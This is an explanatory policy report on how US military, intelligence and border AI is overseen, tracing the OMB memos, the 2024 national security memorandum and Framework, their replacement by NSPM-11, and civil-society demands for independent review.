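# Internal and Independent Oversight of Military and Intelligence AI

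## What is national security AI, and who checks it?

National security AI is AI that a government uses for intelligence, military operations and related secret work. In the United States, most of it belongs to the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) and to the intelligence community, which includes agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Border and law-enforcement agencies also run some of it. Somebody has to check that these systems work and are used lawfully. Internal oversight comes from people who answer to the head of the agency that runs the system. Independent oversight comes from a body whose members, budget, access and right to publish do not depend on that agency. American policy relies heavily on internal oversight for national security AI, and the public rules that bind the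 rest of the government mostly do not cover it.

### What the systems do

Watchlisting software, for example, can combine an agency's travel records, tips and phone contacts for a great many people to suggest who might be a terrorist. An analyst decides whether to add each name to the list, and anyone listed may then be denied a flight or a visa without learning why. Border risk scoring applies the same idea to every passenger on a flight. Software scores them before arrival, and officers question those with high scores.

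Intercepted communications pose a different problem because the NSA collects far more calls and messages, including some from Americans, than its analysts could review. Software can transcribe, translate and rank this material so that analysts read the highest-ranked items first. Probably nobody reads what the software ranks low. In military targeting, software scans drone video and satellite images and marks objects that look like launchers or vehicles. A commander then decides whether to strike, sometimes with the help of another program that estimates how many civilians would die.

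A person formally makes the decision in all of these cases. But people tend to go along with a machine's suggestions, which researchers call automation bias, and even a good tool's suggestions can be mostly wrong when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that ten travellers in a million are dangerous, and that a scoring tool catches nine of them but wrongly flags one per cent of everybody else. It flags about 10,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of whom are dangerous. An agency could truthfully describe that tool as 99 per cent accurate. Whether the tool is worth using depends on its error rates, on what officers do to the people it flags, and on whether anyone outside the programme has examined either.

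The White House treated several of these uses as especially risky in its October 2024 rules. According to the law firm Covington, the rules required extra safeguards for AI that labels people as suspected terrorists or helps decide who enters the country. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

### The legal category

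US law has no separate category for national security AI. It has one for the computer systems in which such AI runs. The definition of a national security system, in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, which GovInfo publishes, covers any information system that an agency, or a contractor acting for it, uses or operates, if the system meets at least one of these conditions:

- it involves intelligence activities;
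- it involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- it involves the command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions;
- procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

The condition about military and intelligence missions excludes routine business systems such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The exclusion applies only to that condition, so a personnel database that stays classified at all times is still a national security system.

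Whether a system counts as national security AI depends mostly on what it does, and only partly on how secret it is. Ownership matters less than one might expect. A contractor's server that sorts intelligence reports qualifies, but the Pentagon's ordinary payroll software does not. Border risk scoring could fall into either category. A tool that uses only airline bookings looks like ordinary administration, while one that also uses intelligence files arguably "involves" intelligence activities. The word "involves" is vague, and the agency that runs the system normally makes the first judgement about whether it qualifies.

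Congress had already left these systems largely to the agencies that own them before anyone wrote rules for AI. Its 2014 information security statute exempts these systems from most of the powers that the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security hold over other federal computers. A neighbouring provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *National security systems*, makes each agency head responsible for the security of the agency's own systems.

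### Two tracks

President Biden built on that division in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), signed on 30 October 2023. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 150 days to write binding guidance on how agencies use AI. The order exempted AI that is a component of a national security system from that guidance. He told his national security staff to draft a separate memorandum within 270 days, covering such AI and military and intelligence uses generally. The memorandum was to include risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of people in the United States and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. The draft was due in late July 2024. That month, twelve civil-society organisations wrote to the White House about what it should contain.

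The civilian rules came first. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, was published on 28 March 2024. Its strictest requirements applied when an AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or safety. OMB listed uses it presumed met this test, including risk assessments of people who intend to travel to the United States and the application of "kinetic force". Agencies had to complete a set of minimum practices for any such system by 1 December 2024 or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

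The agency began with an impact assessment, which set out the system's purpose and expected benefit, how it could fail, whom it could hurt and the quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to go ahead. The agency then tested the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. An agency that could not see a vendor's code or model had to test from the outside, for instance by querying the service and examining its answers.

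OMB then required agencies to "independently evaluate" the AI. The evaluator could be the agency's chief AI officer, an AI oversight board within the agency or one of its existing test offices, as long as the evaluator had no direct part in developing the system. The evaluator therefore had to be independent of the developers but not of the agency, so even the stricter civilian track relied on internal oversight for its most important judgement. Once a system was running, the agency had to monitor it and repeat the real-world tests at least once a year.

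The civilian track made more of this visible to people outside the agency. Agencies had to list their AI uses every year in a public inventory, in plain language. When AI contributed to a decision against someone, the agency had to tell that person and, where practicable, let a human reconsider the decision. A chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a system by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. For purchasing, OMB only recommended that agencies obtain documentation of a product's limits and training data, test the seller's claims in their own setting, and keep enough rights over data to be able to change suppliers.

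This scheme had three national security exemptions, which differed in scope. The broadest excluded all AI in national security systems from the memorandum. Another excused the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from listing their other AI uses individually, although the Pentagon still had to release yearly totals. The third exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices even on systems not classed as national security systems, though OMB encouraged them in a footnote to comply.

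| Where the AI runs | Minimum practices | Individual entries in a public inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, ordinary system | Required | Required |
| Pentagon, ordinary system | Required | Not required |
| Intelligence agency, ordinary system | Encouraged | Not required |
| Any agency, national security system | Outside the memorandum | Outside the memorandum |

OMB intended other rules to cover national security AI. Another footnote pointed to the memorandum still to come and to existing policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence community's ethics principles. The White House issued the second set of rules on 24 October 2024 with its *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), or NSM-25. On paper, the accompanying Framework put every federal use of AI under one set of rules or the other.

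Critics had objected to the exemption well before then. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* focused mainly on notice, because people can start seeking the evidence needed to challenge a decision in court only if they learn that software contributed to it. Telling a suspect about the software that flagged his phone could, however, end the surveillance. That concern seems right for live investigations but weaker for, say, a traveller whom officers stop on every trip for years. It also doesn't justify withholding error rates and test results from a reviewer with a security clearance, who could examine them without alerting anybody. Just Security therefore called for an independent authority over all national security AI, but conceded that no such body replaces notice to the people affected.

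The division into two tracks remains, although the documents that created it have been revoked or replaced. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on Counsel Stack. In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which also leaves out national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The civilian rules still include testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waivers, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 and ordered a new national security policy within 90 days. Agencies must now also keep yearly inventories of national security systems, under a cybersecurity memorandum described in HSToday's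 *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Those inventories cover whole systems, though, and agencies make them available to the National Manager, who is the director of the NSA.

### Who does the checking

Chief AI officers are the closest to the systems, and they must both promote AI in their agency and manage its risks. These duties can conflict, and OMB's 2025 guidance shifted the emphasis toward promotion, calling the officers "change agents and AI advocates" (quoted in ML Strategies, 2025). Privacy and civil liberties officers advise the same agencies on the law and on people's rights, but Just Security warned that leaders often sideline them.

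Inspectors general also work inside an agency, but they have statutory power to audit and investigate it and must report to Congress. At the Pentagon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It is separate from the officials who develop and buy them.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or privacy board, is outside the agencies it reviews but within the executive branch. It has five seats and access to classified material, but its remit is counterterrorism, which excludes much military and counterintelligence work. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of them a technologist.

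The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examines how agencies spend money and run programmes, and publishes much of what it finds. The committees on intelligence, the armed services and appropriations receive classified briefings, control budgets and write the annual defence authorisation act, where Congress usually sets rules for military AI. Courts can order an agency to stop, but only if someone sues. That person must show a concrete injury from a system whose existence may be secret, and the government can ask the judge to exclude the evidence.

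### Five tests of independence

Titles are a poor guide to how independent any of these bodies is. Five questions do better.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the reviewers? An agency head chooses the chief AI officer and can choose another. Members of the privacy board serve six-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party.
2. Who pays? A reviewer whose budget comes from the agency under review has a reason to be gentle. Even with separate money the amount matters: the privacy board had $12.3 million in 2023, when the inspector general of Homeland Security alone had $214.9 million.
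3. Who controls access? A legal right to documents, test data and staff is worth more than an invitation, because a programme office that chooses what to hand over also chooses what the reviewer can find.
4. Who may publish? Agencies usually decide what stays classified, so a reviewer can be free to reach a harsh conclusion and unable to tell anyone outside a secure room.
5. Who can stop a system? Some reviewers can block its use or cut off its money, and others can only recommend.

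Overseers that do well on the other questions tend to do worse on the last, which is whether they can stop a system. The privacy board does fairly well on appointment and access, but it can only advise an agency to end a programme. Under M-24-10, officials inside the agency had the power to withhold approval from a risky system or waive the rules for it. NSPM-11 likewise makes commanders and agency heads, who depend on the system for their missions, accountable for lawful use. Congress and the courts can stop a system from the outside, but only if they find out about it.

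## What did the civil-society coalition ask for in 2024?

The twelve civil-society organisations addressed their July 2024 letter about the coming memorandum to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) announced the letter on 23 July. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published the text.

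About half of the signatories work mainly on technology and rights: Access Now, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Data & Society, EPIC, Fight for the Future and WITNESS. The others work on a broader range of issues: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Public Citizen and UnidosUS. Three people from foreign-policy think tanks signed as individuals, without their employers' endorsement: Kat Duffy and Tarah Wheeler of the Council on Foreign Relations and Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council.

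### The demands

The coalition wanted the White House to build on M-24-10, the civilian rules of March 2024. Its first demands concerned transparency and oversight of national security AI. It asked the government to disclose which systems the national security memorandum covered, how agencies used them and what safeguards applied. Because much of this was secret, the signatories also asked for declassification reviews and unclassified summaries. They wanted agencies to report regularly to congressional committees, the privacy board and the National Security Council, and to waive a safeguard only when strictly necessary and for a limited time. M-24-10 had an exception for critical operations, which an intelligence agency could invoke for much of its work.

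The coalition asked the White House to strengthen the privacy and civil-liberties offices inside agencies by specifying which uses of AI they would examine, what information they would get and what part they would have in decisions. It wrote that these offices had often failed to protect constitutional norms "in the face of operational imperatives".

Even a stronger office would answer to the head of the agency, so the coalition also wanted outside oversight. The letter argued that an agency should not be the only judge of its own compliance, or "grade its own homework". The signatories urged the administration to work with Congress either to give the privacy board a wider remit and more money or to create an equivalent body. A president can order agencies to test, report and disclose, but the privacy board's counterterrorism remit is set by statute. Even if the White House had accepted every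 request in the letter, the memorandum itself would mostly have improved internal oversight, and the wider outside review would still have needed a law.

In their second group of demands, the signatories asked for parity with M-24-10 on assessment, testing, oversight and procurement. Where agencies wrote tailored standards, the signatories wanted some mechanism to keep them as strict as the civilian ones, and they wanted the standards to address algorithmic fairness. Parity would have brought impact assessments and realistic tests into secret programmes, but also M-24-10's weak points, such as evaluators from inside the agency and optional advice on purchasing.

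The third group asked the government to commit itself to existing law, including civil-rights law and the law of war, to collect only the data that a particular programme needs, and to name the uses of AI so dangerous that it must ban or heavily restrict them. The signatories offered their own list:

- mass surveillance, including biometric surveillance;
- target selection for military strikes;
- sentiment analysis and emotion recognition;
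- profiling and risk scoring;
- tools that track legally protected activities, including speech;
- predictive policing;
- social media monitoring;
- immigration enforcement.

The signatories did not separate the uses they wanted banned from those they wanted restricted, and the items on their list differ widely in scope. Emotion recognition is a technique that a government could stop using immediately, while immigration enforcement is a whole function of government, and the signatories presumably meant particular AI tools within it. M-24-10, their chosen baseline, permitted risk scoring of travellers as long as the agency tested it. The coalition did not contradict itself, because it called its demands a minimum, but the letter left unclear whether it wanted agencies to test traveller scoring or end it.

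### The evidence behind the letter

The letter is three pages long and has no footnotes, so readers have to take most of its factual claims on trust. The signatories argued that agencies want AI to help decide whom to watch, search, keep out of the country or kill, and that a mistake in any of these decisions can ruin or end someone's life. They said that even before AI, many of the programmes involved had vague standards and nobody had properly tested whether they worked. AI, they argued, would let agencies run these programmes on more people and make the results harder to question. They also expected AI to be biased in these programmes because it had already shown bias in policing.

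The high stakes are obvious from what the programmes do, but the claims about testing and bias need evidence. Two signatories had supplied much of it three weeks earlier in the *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024). They sent the comment to the privacy board on 1 July, ahead of a public forum on AI in counterterrorism.

The coalition's best example on whether these programmes work is social media vetting, in which officials examine the online accounts of people who want to enter the country. In 2020 the White House office that reviews regulations rejected a Homeland Security plan to collect more account names because the department had not shown that the information was useful. In 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, found that the department's monitoring had "very little impact" on the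 accuracy of screening visa applicants for terrorists. The New York Times did not report this finding until October 2023. Both findings support the coalition's doubts about whether such programmes work, but they fit less well with the claim that nobody had tested them, since officials did examine this one.

The evidence on watchlists is harder to interpret. According to a court brief that the two groups cited, 70 per cent of the US persons who sued over their place on the No Fly List came off it during the litigation. This suggests that the government's routine reviews had missed many mistakes, but it is a poor estimate of the error rate for the whole list, because people who sue probably have unusually strong cases. The government has also acknowledged that more than a third of the people on its main terrorist watchlist are called Mohammed, Ahmed, Mahmoud, Abed or Abdullah, in one spelling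 or another. This indicates that much of the harm from wrong entries falls on communities where these names are common, though it doesn't show that any particular entry is wrong.

The submission argues that software trained on such a list can reinforce the list's errors. Customs and Border Protection, the border agency, uses machine learning to score travellers, and it has used its screening rules to find people to nominate for the watchlist. If the watchlist also supplies the software's examples of dangerous travellers, a wrong entry trains the software to flag similar people. Some of those people are then added to the list, and the next version of the software is trained on their entries too. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, has measured the success of its rules by checking whether flagged passengers later appear on the watchlist. If the rules and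 the list share the same errors, wrongly flagged passengers will appear on the list and the programme will look successful.

It is unclear whether the loop exists. The ACLU and Brennan Center wrote that the agencies "likely" train their models on the watchlist, but acknowledged that nobody had publicly confirmed this. A reviewer with access to the training data could probably find out quickly.

Much of the evidence on bias also concerns people rather than software. An expert analysis from a lawsuit found that in fiscal years 2012 to 2019, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for residence and citizenship, labelled applicants from Muslim-majority countries as security concerns at more than ten times the rate of other applicants. The agency had said only that it "may" use AI in this work. So the analysis describes records that future software might learn from,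 and the claim that such software would be biased is an inference, though a reasonable one.

The submission's evidence about AI came from research in other settings. Facial recognition produced more false matches for women and people of colour than for white men. CDT had found that language software was poor at judging whether a post was "extremist", and that large language models did worse in languages such as Arabic and Urdu. The models in those studies are long out of date, which weakens the studies as evidence about current systems and is a good reason to repeat the tests on whatever the agencies use now.

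On military targeting, the two groups drew on press reports from February 2024 about Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI effort for finding targets. Human analysts identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as snow. With AI, a commander could approve up to 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cut the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Recognising an object is only one step towards a strike, so these figures are not error rates for strikes. They do show that human checks mattered a great deal, while the software left less time for them.

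The letter's remark about commercial products is its best-supported point. Babel Street sells Babel X, a tool that monitors social media and tries to infer people's attitudes from their posts. The FBI bought 5,000 licences in March 2022. Customs and Border Protection also acquired access, as did the State Department for at least a year, and procurement records show sales of the company's software to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command. The same product can therefore be subject to the civilian rules in one office and exempt from them in another, even though it will misread the same posts in both.

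### The case for outside review

The coalition's letter gave no example of an agency failing to police itself, but EPIC (2024) gave several in its own submission to the privacy board. For years, intelligence agencies had bought personal data, including location records, from commercial brokers. A report for the Director of National Intelligence found no overarching rules for these purchases. The director's office did not know how much data the agencies were buying, what kinds, or what they did with it. The agencies also had no shared interpretation of *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruling that requires a warrant for persistent location tracking. EPIC's other main example was the FBI, which had repeatedly broken the rules for searching communications intercepted under Section 702, a foreign-surveillance law.

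These cases support outside review, although an internal review did find one of the problems. The director's own advisers wrote the report on data purchases, but they did so years late, and the public saw it only after EPIC filed a freedom-of-information request. In the FBI's case, the criticism came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, an outside body with access to secrets. EPIC concluded from this history that the agencies' AI "probably" lacked adequate oversight too. Nobody outside had seen enough of the AI to make a better judgement.

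EPIC called the underlying difficulty a "double black box" because the model's workings are hard to explain and the agency using it will not explain its own actions. An official with a security clearance may be unable to understand the model, while an engineer who could understand it may have no clearance. EPIC therefore wanted the board to ask who tests these systems, and whether the testers are independent outsiders with both the clearance and the technical background. It also wanted to know how often human reviewers overrule the software. Reviewers who almost never overrule a tool with a known error rate have probably stopped checking its output.

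The ACLU and Brennan Center told the board that no other part of the executive branch gave these systems independent scrutiny. That is slightly overstated if inspectors general count as independent. The two groups' own information about how the NSA documents its AI tools came from that agency's inspector general, who had found room for improvement. But an inspector general works inside one agency, and software that draws on several agencies' data needs a reviewer who can follow it across all of them.

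The coalition asked the board to catalogue counterterrorism AI and to record which systems agencies had classed as national security systems, and why. The catalogue would include simpler software as well as machine learning, since a secret set of hand-written rules can also get a traveller detained for hours. Even for properly classified systems, the coalition wanted agencies to disclose each system's existence, its general purpose and the rules that govern it. It also proposed that agencies should not use AI that they have not tested sufficiently, that does not work reliably, or that poses risks to people's rights or safety which they cannot effectively reduce. As the letter did, the coalition asked for more resources for internal oversight.

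### The case for moving faster

The coalition's stopping rule puts it at odds with people who think slow adoption is the greater danger. That view had official backing from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 final report set out at length how the United States should invest in AI and described a future of "ubiquitous AI integration" at every stage of intelligence work. By 2024 the Pentagon was also crediting AI with locating rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and with helping to narrow down targets in Iraq and Syria.

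Yet EPIC could quote the same commission to support its own position. The commissioners had called AI "brittle" at the edges of its competence and said it needed more continuous testing than earlier technology. They had also urged special caution with biometric surveillance. So both sides accepted that agencies should test AI, and disagreed more about who should judge the tests and what an agency may do before it has the results.

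The coalition wrote little about that last point. If insufficiently tested AI is banned, analysts who cannot read everything they collect will miss things that even mediocre software might have caught, and the military may need a system in a war before testing is finished. The ACLU and Brennan Center came closest to addressing this in their passage on social media monitoring. They wanted the board to ask agencies for case studies in which AI had helped, compare these with methods that use no AI, and recommend ending the monitoring if the agencies could provide none. This seems fair for a programme that has run for years, especially as the board's members can read classified examples. A new system has no case studies yet, so a limited trial under observation would suit it better than a ban or full use.

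### Defending the civilian rules

By March 2025 civil-society groups had to defend the civilian AI rules they had wanted to extend, because the White House budget office was rewriting them to match President Trump's own AI order. On 6 March or shortly before, more than a dozen organisations, including EPIC (2025), wrote to the office asking it to keep the public inventories of AI uses, the related transparency provisions, and the minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety.

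The coalition gave three reasons for keeping the provisions. First, AI was already widespread in American life and government, so transparency was essential to curb abuses of free speech and civil rights. Second, existing statutes, including the Advancing American AI Act, supported the provisions. Third, the provisions followed principles for federal AI that Trump had set in his first term, in Executive Order 13960. This last reason was shrewd, since it let officials keep the rules without crediting Biden for them. The budget office's replacement memo in April retained testing and impact assessments, though it is impossible to say whether the letter influenced that decision.

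The argument from statute offered much less protection for the systems that worried the coalition in 2024, because the Advancing American AI Act excuses the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from publishing AI inventories.

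## What rules did the White House write, and what replaced them?

Three months after the coalition's letter, President Biden's White House issued rules for national security AI that followed the civilian ones quite closely. NSM-25 set the general policy, and its twelve-page companion, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 Framework), set out the detailed steps. The 2024 Framework applied to AI in the national security systems of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and departments such as Homeland Security, Justice and State. President Trump rescinded both documents on 5 June 2026 through NSPM-11, which is much less detailed and leaves most of the rules to later documents. None of the main later documents appears to be public yet.

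### What the 2024 Framework prohibited

The White House prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to profile or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to unlawfully burden free speech or the right to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion. They could not use it to infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or to infer religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not estimate civilian casualties with AI that was untested or unsupervised. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration status or entry to the country, and it could not replace the human in decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. Intelligence reports based solely on AI had to carry a warning.

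Several of these prohibitions were narrower than they looked. A ban on using AI "unlawfully" added little to existing law, and an agency that tracked protesters could get around the word "solely" by also considering their travel or phone records. All nine applied only when an agency used AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing what they prohibited, so they did not cover unintentional discrimination. The limits on emotion recognition, immigration decisions and nuclear weapons probably mattered most, because existing law did not clearly settle those questions.

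### High-impact uses

A larger group of uses counted as high-impact, which meant that agencies could go ahead only with safeguards. This group included any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. Agencies reviewed their own systems against that definition, but the White House presumed that some uses met it:

- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where the label could affect their liberty, job or ability to enter the country;
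- tracking or identifying people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action;
- determining someone's immigration status;
- handling sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could become weapons;
- running malicious software that can spread or rewrite itself without human oversight;
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

The White House also adopted M-24-10's list of risky uses, but only for activities that took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. The list included the application of "kinetic force", but this restriction excluded strikes abroad that affected only foreigners. Software that picked targets for such a strike could still be high-impact under the general definition, since it plainly affects safety, but the agency using the software decided whether it was. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous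 weapons came under a separate document, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

### The minimum practices

From 22 April 2025, 180 days after the Framework came out, agencies had to follow minimum practices before using any high-impact AI, whether new or already in service. As under M-24-10, an agency began with an impact assessment and then tested the system in realistic conditions. The assessment had to show that the AI would do the job better than the alternatives. If a vendor kept its training data secret, the agency had to obtain a description good enough to judge where the data came from and whether it covered the situations the system would encounter.

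The agency also had to look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, train operators, guard against automation bias, establish who was accountable for decisions and give staff a way to report misuse. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor and test it "regularly", whereas M-24-10 required new real-world tests at least once a year.

Civilian agencies had to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The Framework's main omission was most of this duty, which it kept only for employment decisions about an agency's own personnel and people with job offers. Agencies would normally notify an analyst who lost a promotion partly because of AI, but not a traveller whom officers turned back at the airport for the same reason.

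A chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver with no stated limit. The officer first had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to consult the agency's privacy and civil liberties officers "or other relevant agency officials", so an agency could apparently leave the privacy officers out. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to receive each waiver within three days, with the supporting evidence, while the public received only yearly totals. Civilian agencies had 30 days to report to OMB.

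Agencies also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI, but they did not have to publish it. The inventory had to describe each system's purpose, benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing the risks. Each agency needed an AI governance board of senior officials, including people responsible for privacy, law, budgets and the mission. The chief AI officer, or someone the officer chose, would chair the board.

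Privacy officers had to report on AI oversight at least once a year, in unclassified form as far as practicable. In separate reports already required by a 2007 law, they also had to list every waiver. Those reports go to the agency head, congressional committees and the privacy board, so Congress could see the reasons for individual waivers and not just the totals.

A less noticed provision bears on the watchlist loop that worried the ACLU and the Brennan Center. Within 270 days, departments had to write or update policies on several data problems, including what to do with models trained on information that later proved inaccurate or improperly obtained. The White House did not specify how to handle these models, so a department could have met the requirement without retraining any of them.

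### Who counted as independent

The minimum practices included an evaluation by an "independent reviewing authority" that had no direct part in developing the system. The reviewer had to assess the AI for its intended purpose and planned deployment, and the governance board had to have access to the results. The White House suggested using the chief AI officer or other agency officials with testing duties. Much as in M-24-10, the reviewer therefore had to be independent of the developers but not necessarily of the agency.

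The Framework was weaker than M-24-10 in one respect, because it required agencies to arrange the evaluation only "to the extent practicable". An agency that considered the evaluation impracticable could arguably skip it without breaking the rule, so it needed no waiver and had nothing to report to the White House. To skip operator training, for example, it would have needed a waiver and had to report it.

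The chief AI officer was also an awkward choice of reviewer. The Framework made this official responsible for promoting AI, removing barriers to its use, overseeing compliance and granting waivers. An officer who also did the evaluation would be judging a system they had a duty to promote, for a board they probably chaired. An agency could avoid this conflict by using a separate test office, and a conscientious one probably would have. Privacy officials and lawyers on the board could also object, but they answered to the same agency head.

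### A worked example

Suppose a border agency has built a tool that compares airline bookings with intelligence files and flags passengers as suspected terrorists. Officers question everyone it flags and can nominate them for the watchlist. The tool and its figures are invented, but the steps come from the Framework.

The agency's lawyers first check the tool against the prohibitions and conclude that it is allowed. It does not make the final decision on who enters the country. It raises the scores of people who attended certain political rallies, but it also uses other information, so the agency is not profiling anyone "solely" for exercising their rights. The tool is clearly high-impact, because it labels people as suspected terrorists and the label affects whether they can enter.

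The programme office writes the assessment. It records that the tool learned from the existing watchlist, which the office considers reliable because other agencies vetted the entries. The office then runs a month-long trial on 200,000 passengers, and the tool flags 2,000. If ten travellers in a million are dangerous, the trial group contains about two dangerous people, so the office can learn a lot about false alarms but almost nothing about how many terrorists the tool would miss.

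In the trial, the tool also flags passengers with Arabic names at almost four times the rate of other passengers (600 of 20,000, compared with 1,400 of 180,000). The Framework sets no threshold for an unacceptable disparity. The office wants to investigate, but that would take six months, so it asks for a waiver of the practice on bias because a delay would impede a critical operation. The privacy officer objects. The chief AI officer grants the waiver for a year anyway, carries out the independent evaluation, finds the tool fit for use and presents the results to the governance board, which the same officer chairs. The tool then goes into service.

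The agency has arguably followed the rules, although a stricter one would have refused the waiver or at least given the evaluation to someone else. A year later, the people involved know rather different things.

| Who | What they know |
|---|---|
| Flagged passenger | That officers asked questions, but not that software prompted them |
| Public | How many waivers the department has granted, and whatever the privacy officer can report without secrets |
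| Congress and the privacy board | That the agency waived the practice on bias, with its reasons and evidence, except where these would reveal sources and methods |
| National security adviser | The waiver and its supporting evidence, and the tool's entry in the inventory |
| Governance board | The chief AI officer's evaluation |
| Programme office and chief AI officer | The assessment, the trial results and the evaluation |

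The waiver makes the tool more visible. If the agency had investigated the disparity, judged it acceptable and followed every other practice, it would have had no waiver to report, and Congress might never have heard of the tool. But the officer who granted the waiver decides which evidence to attach, and may leave out the figure of 600 in 20,000.

### How much the coalition got

The Framework gave the coalition a good deal of what it had asked for, especially on the steps that agencies take internally.

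| Demand in the July 2024 letter | Result | What the Framework provided |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to existing law, including civil-rights law and the law of war | Met | A general duty to obey domestic and international law |
| Impact assessments and realistic tests, as in M-24-10 | Met | Agencies had to do both before using high-impact AI |
| Standards on algorithmic fairness | Met | Agencies had to look for harmful bias and reduce it, though with no numerical limit |
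| Disclosure of systems, uses and safeguards | Partly met | Public rules, but a secret inventory |
| Declassification reviews and unclassified summaries | Partly met | Privacy officers' reports with as little secret material as practicable, but no declassification reviews |
| Regular reports to Congress, the privacy board and the National Security Council | Partly met | The inventory for the national security adviser, and only the privacy officers' reports for Congress and the board |
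| Waivers only when strictly necessary, and for a limited time | Partly met | A one-year limit with renewals, and a broad exception for critical operations |
| Stronger privacy and civil-liberties offices | Partly met | A seat on the governance board and a voice on waivers, but no veto |
| Bans or heavy restrictions on the most dangerous uses | Partly met | A ban on most emotion recognition and safeguards for terrorist classification, but no ban on AI that selects targets |
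| Collection of only the data that a programme needs | Not met | New data policies, but no such limit |
| A stronger privacy board or an equivalent body | Not met | No outside reviewer |

The demands that would have given outsiders information or power were the least successful. The White House could have published more of the inventory on its own, but expanding the privacy board's mandate required an act of Congress.

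### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump's NSPM-11 has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the first two, agencies must find missions where AI can help, remove unnecessary barriers, and use commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers where suitable. Assurance requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test it, and no vendor may be able to disable or alter it without the government's approval. Under accountability, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for observing those limits.

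The White House defined its four technical terms. For example, a robust system maintains its performance even outside the conditions its makers intended, and a controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct. But NSPM-11 sets no minimum level for any of the four properties and has no rule on who decides whether a particular system is good enough.

The chain of command has to fill that gap. It runs from the president through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission, each answering to those above. Commanders have a strong reason to care whether a system works because they will be blamed if it fails. This accountability works less well when nobody notices the failure. A misdirected missile usually attracts attention, but officers questioning a passenger for no good reason usually don't, nor does software wrongly ranking an intercepted message as unimportant.

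The Framework lapsed as part of NSM-25's "associated guidance", after its minimum practices had been in force for just over thirteen months. Some of those practices may survive inside agencies, which don't have to revise their own policies until the new guidance comes out.

The border agency's tool would face far fewer requirements under NSPM-11 alone. The agency would have to test it, secure it and make sure its use was lawful. It would not have to classify the tool as high-impact, compare it with other methods, check for differences between demographic groups or ask anyone outside the development team to evaluate it. The programme office could therefore skip the bias check without a waiver. The national security adviser would receive no waiver or inventory entry for the tool, but would hear within 30 days if the agency gave a disfavoured AI contractor a waiver to keep its contract.

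Other law still applies. The privacy officer could examine the tool and mention it to Congress, and the agency's inspector general could audit it. The agency might also keep its old procedures voluntarily. But Congress would no longer learn about the tool through a mandatory report on AI waivers, and the disparity in the trial might remain unknown because nobody had to look for it.

### The documents still to come

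That comparison could soon be out of date, because NSPM-11 ordered several more documents. A governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a revised Directive 3000.09 were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Standard testing methods were due by 3 October. As of early December 2026, none of the four appears to have been published, though officials may have finished some of them on time without releasing them.

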